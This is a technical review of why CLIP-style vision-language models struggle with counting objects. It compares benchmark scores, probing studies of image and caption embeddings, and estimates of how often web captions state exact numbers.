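A low counting score shows a weakness specific to number only if the model does better on other tasks. VALSE, a benchmark from 2022, pairs a picture with a true caption and a slightly altered false one, and three of its parts test counting. Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2023), in *HNC*, ran it on ViLBERT and VisualBERT, two older models trained without CLIP's contrastive loss. Both models scored between 48.9% and 49.8% on the counting parts, where guessing gives 50%, but they did no better at judging whether an object was present at all, so their counting scores don't show a weakness specific to number.

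CLIP's scores vary widely from one property to another. On VisMin, ViT-L/14 got a group score of 78.1% when the edit swapped one object for another and 57.8% when it changed an attribute such as colour. Its score was 18.2% for counts and 1.5% for spatial relations, such as whether a cup stands to the left or right of a plate. The order is the same on EqBen's rendered scenes, where ViT-B/32 scored 22.4% on attributes, 5.8% on counts and 0.8% on locations.

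The VisMin comparison isn't entirely fair because it tests different properties on different kinds of pictures. Awal and colleagues edited real photographs for objects and attributes, but used a generator to draw the whole scene for counts and spatial relations. This difference could explain some of the gap between attributes and counts.

SPEC allows a cleaner comparison because the same procedure produced all of its pictures. Its tasks have different numbers of possible answers, so the last two columns of this table rescale each score, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy.

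| Property in SPEC | Chance | CLIP, picture to caption | CLIP, caption to picture | Rescaled, picture to caption | Rescaled, caption to picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 11.1% | 25.1% | 23.2% | 16 | 14 |
| Size of an object within the picture | 33.3% | 42.5% | 36.1% | 14 | 4 |
| Relative size of two objects | 33.3% | 34.4% | 33.4% | 2 | 0 |
| Position within the picture | 11.1% | 12.6% | 12.3% | 2 | 1 |
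| Relative position of two objects | 25.0% | 28.0% | 26.6% | 4 | 2 |
| Whether an object is present | 50.0% | 58.3% | 51.2% | 17 | 2 |

Naming the object in the counting pictures would score 84 on the same scale. CLIP responds weakly to number by comparison, but more strongly than it responds to position or relative size. When CLIP chooses a picture to match a caption, number has the highest rescaled score of the six properties. CLIP does noticeably better than guessing at whether an object is present only when it chooses between captions.

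The OpenCLIP models that scored between 43% and 64% on shortened CountBench captions also handled number better than spatial relations. Kamath and colleagues tested the same models on whether one household object in a photograph was on, under, to the left of or to the right of another. The models scored between 26% and 31%, where guessing gives 25%. On captions containing "not", such as "a photo of a chair that is not red", the standard models scored between 11% and 14%, where guessing again gives 25%. Each test used different pictures, so the exact differences between scores mean little, but counting was the only test on which all these models clearly beat chance.

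Across these tests, CLIP-style models respond to the number of objects much less than to what the objects are, and generally less than to their colour and other attributes, but more than to where they are.

### Where generated pictures and web pictures disagree

CLIP ViT-B/32 performs similarly on the two kinds of test. It scores 25.1% on SPEC and 21% to 32% across the three CountBench runs, and both tests offer nine choices. SPEC's pictures of nine objects are not product sheets from the web and its captions contain no stock phrases, so CLIP does not seem to need such clues to reach its modest CountBench score. The similarity could still be partly a coincidence, because SPEC includes single objects, which should make it easier, while its unusual pictures may make it harder.

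The CLIP scores above come from OpenAI's models, so they don't show whether the OpenCLIP models' high CountBench scores would hold up on controlled pictures. OpenCLIP may well have trained on CountBench's pictures, but a model trained before Peng and colleagues generated SPEC's pictures in 2023 can't have seen those. If OpenCLIP kept its lead over OpenAI's CLIP on SPEC, memorised test pictures would be unlikely to explain it.

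Progress on generated pictures doesn't necessarily carry over to web pictures. Awal and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 on SPEC's training data, which raised its picture-to-caption accuracy across all of SPEC from 33% to 87%, but its CountBench score fell slightly, from 33.7% to 32.1%. The SPEC figures include size and position as well as number, so they don't show how much the model's counting improved. Still, the large gain on SPEC without any gain on CountBench is a reason to use both tests.

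Unfamiliar style could explain some of the difference. *EqBen* also includes items with pictures made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. CLIP ViT-B/32 got a group score of 79.0% on those, compared with 9.7% on the rendered scenes as a whole. Wang and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion's pictures resemble the data such models train on, because the generator learned from similar data. But the Stable Diffusion items swap objects, scenes or attributes and never change the number, so they are probably easier regardless of style. We can't tell from this comparison how much style alone lowers the counting score.

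Researchers who build these tests accept less familiar images in exchange for more control. *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (2025), a study of generative vision-language models, used synthetic pictures because the researchers could not rule out other influences on the answer with real photographs. They acknowledge that the synthetic pictures may differ from anything in the models' training data.

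Keeping the scene constant doesn't remove the link between number and area either. Nine snowboards cover nine times the area of one unless they shrink, and erasing a dog from a VisMin scene always reduces the area dogs cover. If CLIP's picture vectors tracked how full a picture is, and its vectors for larger number words lay in the direction of fuller pictures, CLIP would beat chance on SPEC without representing number. Scoring CLIP separately on Fu and colleagues' basic and constant-area pictures would test this better, provided the objects were large enough to remain visible after the pictures were reduced to 224 pixels.

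## Is the number lost in the image encoder, the text encoder or the match between them?

No single weak point explains CLIP's low counting scores. Its caption vectors encode number words at least roughly, and its patch features contain enough information about where objects are for a trained program to count them. The failure seems to occur somewhere between the patch features and the comparison with captions. However, the clearest evidence that the comparison itself fails comes from other models or from properties other than number.

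### Number words in caption vectors

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can CLIP Count Stars?*, took 25 quantity words, from zero to a hundred, and measured the distance between every pair of word vectors in nine of OpenAI's CLIP models. Words for nearby quantities had more similar vectors than words for distant ones, so the text encoder distinguishes number words and places them in roughly numerical order. However, the words from about ten to thirteen lay unusually far from the rest.

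The team then tested whether CLIP has a sense of large and small. They reasoned that if it did, a word's similarity to "more" should rise with the quantity it names, and its similarity to "fewer" should fall. Neither happened, and "zero" was the closest word to both. The curves for the nine models had peaks and troughs in roughly the same places, so the pattern isn't specific to one model. The team concluded that CLIP does not understand quantity in text.

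Their evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. "Fewer" and "more" compare two amounts without naming either, and seven is more than five but fewer than nine. A text encoder could represent every number perfectly without placing "ninety" near "more". The similarities to the two words also rise and fall together, which suggests that both depend mostly on something "fewer" and "more" have in common. Subtracting one similarity from the other would remove that common part and make a better test. The word list also mixes forms such as "three", "thirteenth" and "hundreds", so some of the distances may reflect grammar.

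A stricter test of what a vector contains is to rebuild the caption from it. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained T5-large, a language model, to reproduce a caption from its vector. They used the text of about three million web captions, without images. They tested the model on new captions of a fixed form, such as "two orange cats", and accepted only word-for-word matches. For comparison, they did the same with SentenceBERT, a text-only model trained to judge how similar sentences are.

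| Type of caption | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a cat" | 3.0% | 33.0% | 54.0% |
| "two cats" | 0.3% | 3.0% | 37.3% |
| "an orange cat" | 38.2% | 81.8% | 91.8% |
| "two orange cats" | 15.0% | 14.8% | 56.6% |
| "a cat yawning" | 15.4% | 71.6% | 78.4% |
| "two cats yawning" | 9.4% | 16.8% | 33.2% |
| "two cats and four dogs" | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Exact reconstruction of captions is an unreliable test of whether CLIP's vectors keep the number word. For ViT-L/14, replacing "an orange cat" with "two orange cats" lowers the share of exact reconstructions by 67 points, compared with 35 for SentenceBERT, which suggests that the number word is nearly gone. But the smaller CLIP model recovers even "a cat", which has no number word to lose, only 3% of the time. Some errors may come from T5, which tends to add details to short captions, turning "a tarantula" into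 "a tarantula in a hand".

Kamath, Hessel and Chang report that CLIP's errors on number captions are often nearly correct, as when "three shrimps" is recovered as "three of shrimp". Exact matching counts this as a failure even though the number is right. The table therefore overstates how often the number itself is lost, and scoring only the number word would measure this better. The failures on captions with two numbers are harder to explain this way, but SentenceBERT fails on all of those captions too, so the failure isn't specific to contrastive training.

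T5 can also decode a vector much more flexibly than any part of CLIP can. If it recovers a number, the vector contains that number in some form, but possibly one that a dot product with an image vector can't use. If it fails, the number could still be there, because T5 may be biased toward more common phrases.

A firmer reason to think that CLIP's caption vectors encode number is that CLIP beats chance on CountBench, which no model could do if its caption vectors ignored the number word. Zhang, Chen and Lee also found a count direction in CLIP's text vectors that carries over from one kind of object to another.

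So the text encoder can't be the whole problem, though it may contribute, particularly in long captions or for large numbers whose vectors lie close together.

### Why close picture vectors can still differ in number

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also generated pictures with different numbers of circles in random positions. The pictures' vectors were close together, and the team took this as a sign that CLIP has difficulty distinguishing the numbers.

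A small distance between image vectors doesn't by itself show that the image encoder loses the number. All the pictures contain only circles, so their vectors should be close whether or not they encode number. A better baseline would be the distance between two pictures with the same number of circles in different places, which the paper doesn't report.

Even if those distances turned out to be the same, a probe might still read the number. The distance between two vectors adds up their differences in every direction, while a probe can pick out one direction and ignore the rest. Suppose the vectors of pictures with two circles scatter around one average and those of pictures with three around another. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the averages and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the vectors scatter in each direction. If the scatter is normal and the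 same for both numbers, a classifier that projects the vectors onto a direction $w$ and draws its boundary midway between the averages is right with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\Delta\mu}{2\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma\,w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) uses this formula for telling left from right, and it applies equally to telling two from three. Accuracy depends on how far apart the averages are compared with the scatter along $w$. Scatter in other directions makes no difference.

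In an example with invented numbers, the vectors for pictures of circles vary in only two directions. The first reflects where the circles are and has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the number of circles doesn't affect it. Along the second, adding a third circle moves the vector by 0.02, and the standard deviation among pictures with the same number of circles is only 0.005. The typical (root-mean-square) distance is then 0.142 between two pictures with the same number of circles and 0.143 between a picture of two and a picture of three. That difference would be too small to notice on a chart of distances, but a probe on the second direction would tell two circles from three correctly 97.7% of the time.

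The circle pictures may not work like this at all, and CLIP may really have lost the number, but distances can't show whether it has. The team also found an exception when they compared the pictures with the words "fewer" and "more". The similarities stayed nearly flat for most models but varied a good deal for the two ViT-L models. The team took this to mean that these two larger models encode differences in the number of circles, but not which number is larger.

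### Counting from the patches

Engineers have built object counters on CLIP's patch features. These counters need a density map, which is a grid of numbers over the picture that sum to the count. People mark each object in the training pictures with a dot, and each dot becomes a small blob whose values sum to one. A picture of 40 apples therefore has a map that sums to 40, however large the apples are.

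In CLIP-Count, Jiang and colleagues project each patch feature to a vector of 512 numbers so that it can be compared directly with the vector of a caption naming the object. A patch-text contrastive loss pulls patches that contain the object towards the caption and pushes the others away. Further layers combine the patches with the caption, and a decoder turns the result into a density map. The sum of the map's values is the count.

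*VLCounter* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2024) starts from a simpler system called VLBase, which computes the cosine similarity between each patch and the caption. This gives a map of where the picture looks most like, say, "apples". A decoder turns this map and the patch features into the density map. The full VLCounter adds three components that adapt CLIP's features to counting.

Both teams trained on FSC-147, a dataset of 6,135 pictures covering 147 kinds of object, and tested on kinds not in the training pictures. The errors below are the average difference between the predicted and true counts.

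| System | How much of CLIP's image processing the training adapted | Average error on FSC-147 test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Count, reduced version | none (encoder frozen) | 28.84 |
| CLIP-Count, reduced version | the whole image encoder | 22.51 |
| CLIP-Count, reduced version | a few added vectors in each layer | 18.77 |
| CLIP-Count, complete | the same, plus the patch-text loss | 17.78 |
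| VLBase | no counting-specific adaptation | 32.20 |
| VLCounter | added vectors in each layer and other components | 17.05 |

A second test, on aerial photographs of car parks averaging 62 cars each, gives a better idea of the size of these errors. VLBase's counts were off by an average of 20.47 cars and VLCounter's by 6.46. Neither system had trained on these photographs.

CLIP's unmodified patch features support only crude counting, even with a trained decoder. But the adaptation that helped CLIP-Count most left the encoder's original weights unchanged and added vectors with about 0.7 million trainable parameters. It cut the error by about a third, more than retraining the whole encoder did. Much of what a counter needs must therefore already be in CLIP, although the added vectors change what the encoder computes and might supply some of it.

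Jiang and colleagues write that the original CLIP inherently lacks the ability to locate objects, while Kang and colleagues find that patch-caption similarity already gives a decoder a decent clue to where the objects are. Both could be right, because finding the region that looks like apples isn't the same as separating one apple from the next. The raw similarity map highlights the whole area the apples cover, so summing it would measure something closer to area than to number. Training on dots teaches the decoder to give each apple the same total.

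*Open-world Text-specified Object Counting* (2023) found that counting on FSC-147 was generally less accurate with three frozen CLIP encoders than with a frozen encoder trained another way. However, that other encoder had already been trained on images from FSC-147, so the comparison doesn't show that contrastive training caused the difference.

None of these systems solves CLIP's original matching problem. Their captions name the object but leave out the number, so the systems never have to match a picture of six apples with the word "six". They get the number by summing the values in a map, a step that people designed. Their results show that patch features contain usable information about separate objects, but reveal little about the embedding of the whole picture.

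### From many patches to one vector

In a vision transformer, the embedding comes from an extra vector that the encoder processes alongside the patches. This vector collects information through attention, which averages the patches' features using weights that sum to one. Averaging preserves counts poorly. If the extra vector attended only to patches with dogs in them, and those patches all had the same features, the result would be the same for one dog as for six.

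Some information about number survives if the background gets part of the attention. Suppose that each dog fills one of 196 patches and that a dog patch gets 150 times the weight of a background patch. The dogs' total share of the attention is then

$$\frac{150k}{150k+(196-k)}$$

for $k$ dogs. This comes to 43% for one dog, 61% for two and 70% for three, but 86% for eight and 88% for nine. The second dog changes the mixture by 17 percentage points and the ninth by little more than one. A model that worked like this would find small numbers much easier than large ones, as CLIP does on CountBench.

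This calculation covers a single attention step with invented weights and is not a measurement of CLIP. A real encoder has many layers, with several sets of attention weights in each and other operations between them. It could compute a count in earlier layers and pass it on. The example shows only that information about number can weaken at this step even if every patch encodes its dog perfectly.

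Other findings suggest that the single image vector becomes less precise as pictures contain more objects. Koishigarina and colleagues repeated their colour probes on scenes with more objects. Accuracy on image vectors fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, but accuracy on text vectors stayed above 80%. They suggest that captions keep objects separate because each object has its own words, while the image encoder has to separate objects that may overlap.

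*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports a related effect in ordinary photographs. As the number of labelled objects in a picture rises, the picture's vector gets further from the vector of each object's label. Beyond six to eight objects, the labels are about as close to images of random noise as they are to the picture. Both results indicate that the vector of a crowded picture holds less information about each object, though neither result is about the number of identical objects.

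The image embedding still holds some information about number. Zero-shot accuracy gives a minimum for how much, because the captions act as a linear classifier and the best possible linear probe must do at least as well. *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues, 2025) tested two contrastive models on 17,496 pictures of one to nine identical shapes on a black background. CLIP ViT-L/14 picked the right number for 20.52% and CoCa for 48.16%, where guessing gives 11.11%. Linear classifiers on CoCa's image embeddings, one for each kind of shape, can therefore average at least 48.16%. CLIP's minimum is much lower, and only a trained probe can show how far the best linear classifier would exceed it.

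A count in the vector is also of limited use unless it is tied to a kind of object. For a picture of three dogs and five cats, the vector would have to encode both numbers and which animal each belongs to. CoCa scored 58.7% on large magenta circles alone and 9.8%, slightly worse than guessing, when the team added large red circles. That would make sense if its vector mainly encoded the total number of shapes. But the team compared each picture with the possible answers, and if these gave only a number, nothing indicated which circles to count.

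### When both sides encode the difference but do not agree

If the picture's vector does contain the count, the caption still has to pick it out. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) points out that the weights a caption supplies have to work for many pictures, whatever else those pictures show. The weights for "three dogs", for example, have to work for dogs on beaches and dogs on sofas. Reading the count with a trained probe is easier because the probe's weights can be fitted to one kind of picture, such as pictures of circles.

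CLIP's results on simple shapes suggest that any number signal the captions pick up depends on the kind of object. Its accuracy varied more across the four kinds of shape (standard deviation 9.35 points) than across the six colours (2.16 points). A general direction for number in the embedding space should work about as well for squares as for stars.

The earlier formula shows how captions can fail where a probe succeeds. In the invented circle pictures, a probe was right 97.7% of the time. Let $w$ be the difference between the vectors for "three circles" and "two circles", scaled to length 1, and suppose it has a component of 0.1 in the direction that reflects number and 0.995 in the one that reflects position. Adding a circle still raises the relative score of "three circles" on average, but the circles' positions affect that score far more, so the captions give the right number only 50.4%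 of the time. A positive average response to number isn't enough if the score also responds strongly to things that vary more.

A similar problem occurs with left and right. *Discarded or Unreachable?* tests how well probes and captions can each recover an object's side from the output of ten image encoders. Probes on the final vectors were correct 65.0% to 81.6% of the time for nine encoders and 93.7% for the tenth, while real captions stayed near 50%.

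Captions might fail because their vectors lie in a part of the shared space that lacks information about object number. To check this, the paper finds the best classifier within the 128 directions that account for about 85% of the variation in 20,000 caption vectors.

| Encoder | Best direction among those captions use | Real captions | Cosine between the caption difference and the best direction |
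|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 69.0% | 52.4% | −0.071 |
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B | 72.8% | 51.0% | −0.038 |
| CLIP trained on DataComp | 83.5% | 49.0% | −0.000 |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder | 93.2% | 51.0% | −0.011 |
| CLIP with a ConvNeXt encoder | 97.1% | 48.1% | +0.079 |

The directions exist and lie within the space in which caption vectors vary. But the difference between the vectors for a "left" caption and a "right" caption is almost perpendicular to them, so information about left and right is lost in the match between image and text.

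Number differs from position because CLIP matches images to captions better than chance when the captions differ in number, but barely better than chance when they differ in position. The directions that represent number in the image and text embeddings must therefore agree at least a little. The same comparison between a probe, the best direction available to captions and the captions themselves would show how much of the weakness in counting comes from poor alignment. Larger models wouldn't necessarily fix poor alignment, since an image encoder can capture more about a picture without making that information easier to match with captions.

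### Models that register the stones but can't name the number

Research on generative vision-language models offers a more direct comparison for number. For *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Pang, Hou and colleagues at ETH Zürich trained a small model from scratch to count the black stones in pictures of Go boards, with white stones as distractors. The model learned to count characters in text up to 99, but its training pictures contained at most 49 black stones. It then gave the right number for every picture with up to 49 black stones and for almost none with 50 to 99.

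The team checked whether the image encoder was failing to register the extra stones. Each stone fitted exactly into one of the board's 361 patches. They trained a linear probe $f$ to decide from a patch's feature vector $z_i$ whether it held a black stone, answering 1 or 0, and added up the answers:

$$N_H=\sum_{i=1}^{361} f(z_i).$$

Although trained only on boards with up to 49 black stones, the probe gave correct totals for up to 120. Masking the vectors of one to five black stones lowered the model's own answer by exactly the number masked, so the model was using these features to count.

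A repeat of the test on Qwen3-VL-32B, a large generative model, used smaller boards and up to 20 black stones. The model's accuracy dropped sharply after five stones and approached zero by fifteen, while the probe's total was off by less than 0.1 on average. The researchers concluded that the models encode the quantity but fail to convert it into a number word.

The probe only classifies whether each patch contains a black stone, and the researchers add up the results. An encoder that recorded only the colour of each patch would pass. The result shows that the models detect individual stones, but it doesn't show that any vector in them represents a quantity such as "75".

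The team came closer with a different experiment, in which they trained the small model to judge whether a board and a string of characters contained the same number of items. The training pictures again had no more than 49 stones, but here the model had to combine the patches itself. It was right more than 70% of the time for boards with 50 to 99 stones, where guessing gives 50%, although it could hardly name any of those numbers. Its accuracy began to fall partway through that range and reached chance above 100 stones.

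The team proposes that the model fails because it represents number separately for pictures and for text. They looked for the smallest set of attention heads that the small model needed to count stones, and the smallest set it needed to count characters. In 73.58% of cases, the two sets had no heads in common. CLIP might have a similar split, with one direction for number in pictures and another for number in captions.

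The findings don't transfer directly to CLIP, because a generative model can use every patch while it produces an answer. CLIP discards the patches, so its embedding could lose the number even if a probe could recover it perfectly from the patches. The small model also failed on numbers that were never paired with pictures in its training, whereas CLIP's training data includes many captions with "six" or "seven". Qwen3-VL's trouble with six to twenty stones is a closer parallel.

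Alghisi and colleagues used a probe that is somewhat more relevant to CLIP. They averaged the features from each generative model's image encoder into a single vector, trained a linear classifier to read the number of shapes from it, and report that the vector contained enough information for the task. In LLaVA-OneVision, a classifier on the language model's last layer was almost perfect, but the model's own output layer, which turns the same information into words, was about 30 points less accurate. The other generative models showed a similar pattern.

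An average of patches can therefore preserve number, at least in these models and for up to nine simple shapes. But more shapes cover more of the picture, so the classifier may have relied on the area covered rather than the number of shapes. The team also used the same arrangements of shapes for all 24 combinations of shape and colour. Unless they put all the images that shared an arrangement in either the training or the test data, the classifier could have recognised arrangements it had already seen. Many generative models take their image encoder from CLIP or a similar model, but their developers may train it further, so it may contain information about number that contrastive training didn't provide.

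The team then retrained only the output layer of five generative models. Average accuracy on the simple shapes rose by 17.1 points, to 78.1%, so a good part of the error there came from a poor mapping between features and number words. On real photographs, the same retraining raised accuracy by only 4.5 points, to 62.2%.

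## How often do captions state an exact number?

CLIP's trouble with number may come partly from captions that leave the number out, since the small Go-board model failed on numbers that its training had never paired with pictures. Many OpenCLIP models were trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion English web captions. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 1.7% of these captions give the number of objects visible in the picture.

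### From number words to counted objects

To get this estimate, they searched the captions for the words "two" to "ten" and the figures "2" to "10", and found at least one in 8.8% of captions. They then checked 100 of these captions by hand to see whether the number counted something visible in the picture. About 19 must have passed, since 19% of 8.8% gives the estimate of 1.7%.

They did the same for the captions in COCO and the training text of two generative vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo. Paid workers wrote the captions for COCO, a research collection of everyday photographs. Each model's training text combines several datasets.

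| Text | Contains a number from two to ten | Share of those that truly count (inferred) | Estimated share of all text that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 8.8% | 19% | 1.7% |
| COCO | 10.8% | 96% | 10.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 12.4% | 48% | 6.0% |
| Molmo training data | 28.8% | 58% | 16.8% |

The estimate is rough because it comes from a sample of 100, of which 19 passed. The true figure for LAION-2B could easily be anywhere from 1.1% to 2.4%, still far below COCO's. The search also leaves out phrases such as "a pair of" and "a dozen", although Kamath and colleagues sampled captions to check that their keywords weren't missing much.

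For comparison, the word "black" occurs in 3.2% of LAION-2B captions, nearly twice the estimated share for all counts from two to ten combined. The comparison is a little unfair because the 3.2% comes from a plain search, which will include some captions that use "black" in a name rather than for a visible colour.

### What the other numbers mean

In about four in five LAION captions that contain a number, the number isn't a count of anything visible in the image. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* lists times, addresses, ages, temperatures and model names such as "iPhone 5" as other uses. An earlier version of the paper also lists measurements, software versions and quantities of things outside the image.

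Some captions copy a number printed in the image, such as the "23" on a basketball shirt. Such a caption rewards a model for reading the number rather than counting objects. According to *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), around 15% of the words in LAION captions also appear as text in the picture. This figure covers all words, so the share for numbers could be higher or lower.

COCO's much higher share of true counts makes sense because its workers had to describe what they saw, while people also write web captions to sell things or label files. GPT-4 generated much of LLaVA-1.5's data, and Kamath and colleagues found that many of the false hits there were wrong counts. These may do more harm than dates, since they give the wrong number for an object that is in the picture.

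### Two estimates for LAION

The CountBench filter gives a much lower figure. It passed about 158,000 pictures for "two" and 100 for "ten". Even if it had passed as many pictures for every number from two to ten as it did for "two", the total would be 1.4 million, or 0.36% of LAION-400M.

The two estimates are compatible because the filter rejects many captions that a person would accept. It ignores digits, which are more common than number words in LAION captions. It also compares the stated number with the count of the most numerous object detected, so a correct caption about two dogs fails if three people are standing behind them. Kamath and colleagues' figure is therefore the better estimate of how many captions state a count, while the filter better shows how steeply the number of captions falls from "two" to "ten".

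Detector errors make that fall look steeper than it is. If the detector finds each object independently 90% of the time, it gets the full count for 81% of pairs but only 35% of groups of ten. This would inflate the ratio of captions with "two" to captions with "ten" by a factor of 2.3. If it finds each object 80% of the time, the factor is 6. Correcting for that would still leave about 260 captions with "two" for every one with "ten".

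In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) searched LAION-2B captions for numbers from one to ten, took 5% of the matches, and had a language model discard prices, dates, technical specifications, measurements and the like. Small numbers were again more common than large ones. However, the artificial training sets they modelled on this pattern contain only six times as many pictures of two objects as of ten. If the real captions they kept show a similarly small difference, one reason may be that the language model read only the text, so it would keep a listing for ten chairs even if the photograph showed one.

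### Why "a group of cats" is usually enough

Captions seldom state an exact number. Kamath and colleagues explain this with two maxims from Paul Grice's 1975 account of the unspoken rules people follow in conversation. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, and the maxim of relevance is to keep to the matter at hand. Writing "six cats" takes more effort than "a group of cats" because the writer has to count, and few readers care whether there were six or seven.

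The Rational Speech Act model, a mathematical account of such choices, treats them as a trade-off between information and effort. In a simplified form, the odds that a writer chooses the exact number are

$$\frac{P(\text{"six cats"})}{P(\text{"a group of cats"})}=e^{\alpha(g-c)}.$$

Here $g$ is how much more the exact number tells readers about what they want to know, $c$ is the extra effort of stating it, and $\alpha$ is how consistently the writer picks the better option. For two or three cats, $c$ is close to zero because people recognise such numbers at a glance. Beyond about four, each additional cat adds counting time, while $g$ stays small. Exact numbers should therefore become rarer as groups get larger. Asking writers for counts raises $g$ and should make exact numbers more common.

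The first prediction fits the way people describe pictures when nobody has asked them to count. In *How Do People Quantify Naturally*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 50 Mandarin speakers pictures of 2 to 99 objects of one kind and collected 2,000 free descriptions. The speakers gave exact numbers mostly for small sets. For larger sets, they increasingly used grouping phrases or mentioned no quantity. A phrase meaning "a flock of" appeared in 187 of the 500 written descriptions of animals, and 332 of all 2,000 descriptions gave no quantity. Set sizes were spread roughly evenly from 2 to 99, so these totals mostly reflect groups too large to take in at a glance.

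*A Large-Scale Multilingual Study of Visual Constraints on Linguistic Selection of Descriptions* (Berger, Frermann and colleagues, 2023) analysed about three million captions in English, German, Chinese and Japanese. A number above one appeared in 13% of the English captions, close to the 10.8% that Kamath and colleagues found for COCO. In COCO captions, numbers became more common as the number of labelled objects in the picture rose to four, then less common, while words such as "some" and "a few" kept becoming more common.

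The peak at four matches the largest number of objects people can recognise without counting, but this match is weaker evidence than it looks because Berger and colleagues counted labelled objects of every kind. A picture in the "four" group might show two dogs and two people, and its caption might say "two dogs".

Numbers were more common in Chinese captions (34%) than in German (19%) or Japanese (13%). Most of the Chinese captions came from a separate image collection, and annotators may have had different instructions, so the gap doesn't show that Chinese speakers count more. When German and English speakers described the same photographs, they tended to use numbers for the same ones (correlation 0.87). In 105 photographs, every caption in English, German and Chinese gave a number. These typically showed several people doing the same thing in a regular arrangement, a little like the grids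 in CountBench.

### Missing numbers and missing pictures

Writers' habits are only one possible reason why counts are rare. For any number $n$,

$$P(\text{caption counts } n \text{ objects})=P(\text{picture has } n)\times P(\text{writer states } n\mid\text{picture has } n).$$

Only the last term measures reporting bias, the tendency to leave out what is obvious, hard to state or of no interest. The 1.7% for LAION-2B combines both terms over the numbers from two to ten. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) notes more generally that a word can be rare in captions because the thing itself is rare or because people seldom mention it.

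How often captions state a number seems to depend both on how readily people state it and on how often pictures show that many objects. Most of the counts that Kamath and colleagues found were "two", which is easy to state. They also noticed that fewer pictures contained more than two of any given object, but they don't report how many fewer, so the size of this effect is unknown. To the extent that "six" is rare because few photographs show six of anything, better captions for the same photographs won't help much.

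### Asking writers for counts

To separate reporting bias from the choice of pictures, Kamath and colleagues had online workers caption the same 100 random COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. COCO's original instructions don't ask for counts, but the other three sets do: those for LLaVA-1.5, those for PixMo (the caption collection made for Molmo), and a set the researchers wrote themselves. The workers had to write at least eight words, with no upper limit.

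With COCO's instructions, 23% of the captions contained a real count. The other three sets of instructions said to include counts, and the share averaged 40% across them, with 38% for LLaVA-1.5's, 43% for PixMo's and 39% for the researchers' own. The 17-point increase has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences among those three sets could be.

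Kamath and colleagues argue that if counts were rare because they are hard to put into words, asking for them would have made no difference. The result supports reporting bias as one cause, but about 60% of the captions still contained no count when the instructions asked for one. Some of the photographs may have shown only single objects, with nothing to count. The study doesn't report how many did, so we can't tell how often writers left out a number they could have given.

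The starting figure of 23% is also puzzling, because it is more than twice the 10.4% estimated for COCO's own captions. A random sample of 100 would rarely differ that much by chance. Perhaps the new workers wrote longer captions, which are more likely to include a number.

A smaller test supports this explanation. Workers again captioned 50 of the photographs under COCO's instructions but had to write at least 50 words, and 25 of the 50 captions contained a count. For counting, requiring more words worked about as well as asking for counts. But none of the long captions used negation or mentioned events before or after the picture, so Kamath and colleagues' conclusion that length alone can't overcome reporting bias holds for those two cases.

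### Does more counting data help?

If models count poorly because their training data contains few counts, adding more should help. Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to collect a large new set of captions, so they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on existing data: 9,000 counting examples from TallyQA, a dataset of questions about how many objects a picture shows, and 17,138 examples from LLaVA-1.5's own data. This brought the share of counting data to 39%, the same share their instructions had produced. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on an equally large set drawn only from LLaVA-1.5's data, in which they estimated the share at 6.9%.

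The model scored 54.4% on the paper's 507 CountBench pictures after training with the added counts and 50.7% after training without them. The paper gives the model's score before fine-tuning as 49.8%, but no whole number of correct answers out of 507 rounds to that. The main results list the same model at 48.9%, which is 248 correct answers, so 49.8% may be 48.9% with two digits swapped.

The gain from the added counts is 3.7 points, or 19 pictures. This gain would be convincing if one copy was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 90 pictures, but Kamath and colleagues don't report the number of such pictures.

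Even if the gain is real, some of it may have come from practice with the question format, since both TallyQA and the test use questions answered with a number. The model is also generative, so the result doesn't show how extra counts would affect a model trained with a contrastive loss. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* comes closer to testing that, since adding checked counting captions raised CLIP's accuracy by 11 points with the usual loss.

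### Thirty-four million counts

CLIP models probably handle a number worse when captions rarely state it. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that the models' zero-shot performance rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of how often a concept occurs in their training data. Each tenfold drop in frequency should therefore lower performance by about the same number of points. "Ten" passed the CountBench filter about 1,600 times less often than "two", a little over three tenfold drops, so performance should be much worse on ten objects than on two if the trend holds. Jeong and colleagues likewise found that the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 was more accurate for numbers that appear more often in LAION-2B's captions.

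The same trend makes the overall weakness harder to explain. An estimated 1.7% of two billion captions is still about 34 million, compared with 64 million that contain "black". On a logarithmic scale, this gap is about a quarter as large as a tenfold difference. The trend is an average over many concepts, so it can't predict exactly how well models learn number, but it gives no obvious reason why counts as a whole should be much harder to learn than a common colour.

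Models can also learn to count from far fewer examples. Jeong and colleagues trained small image generators on rendered pictures of one to ten spheres. The generators counted badly when trained on too few pictures, whether or not the numbers were balanced, but with enough pictures they reliably produced the right number even when small numbers were much more common. The largest unbalanced set had 100,000 pictures, of which 3,000 showed ten spheres. If LAION-2B's 34 million counts had the same ratio of twos to tens as in the CountBench filter's results, they could include as many as 21,500 with "ten".

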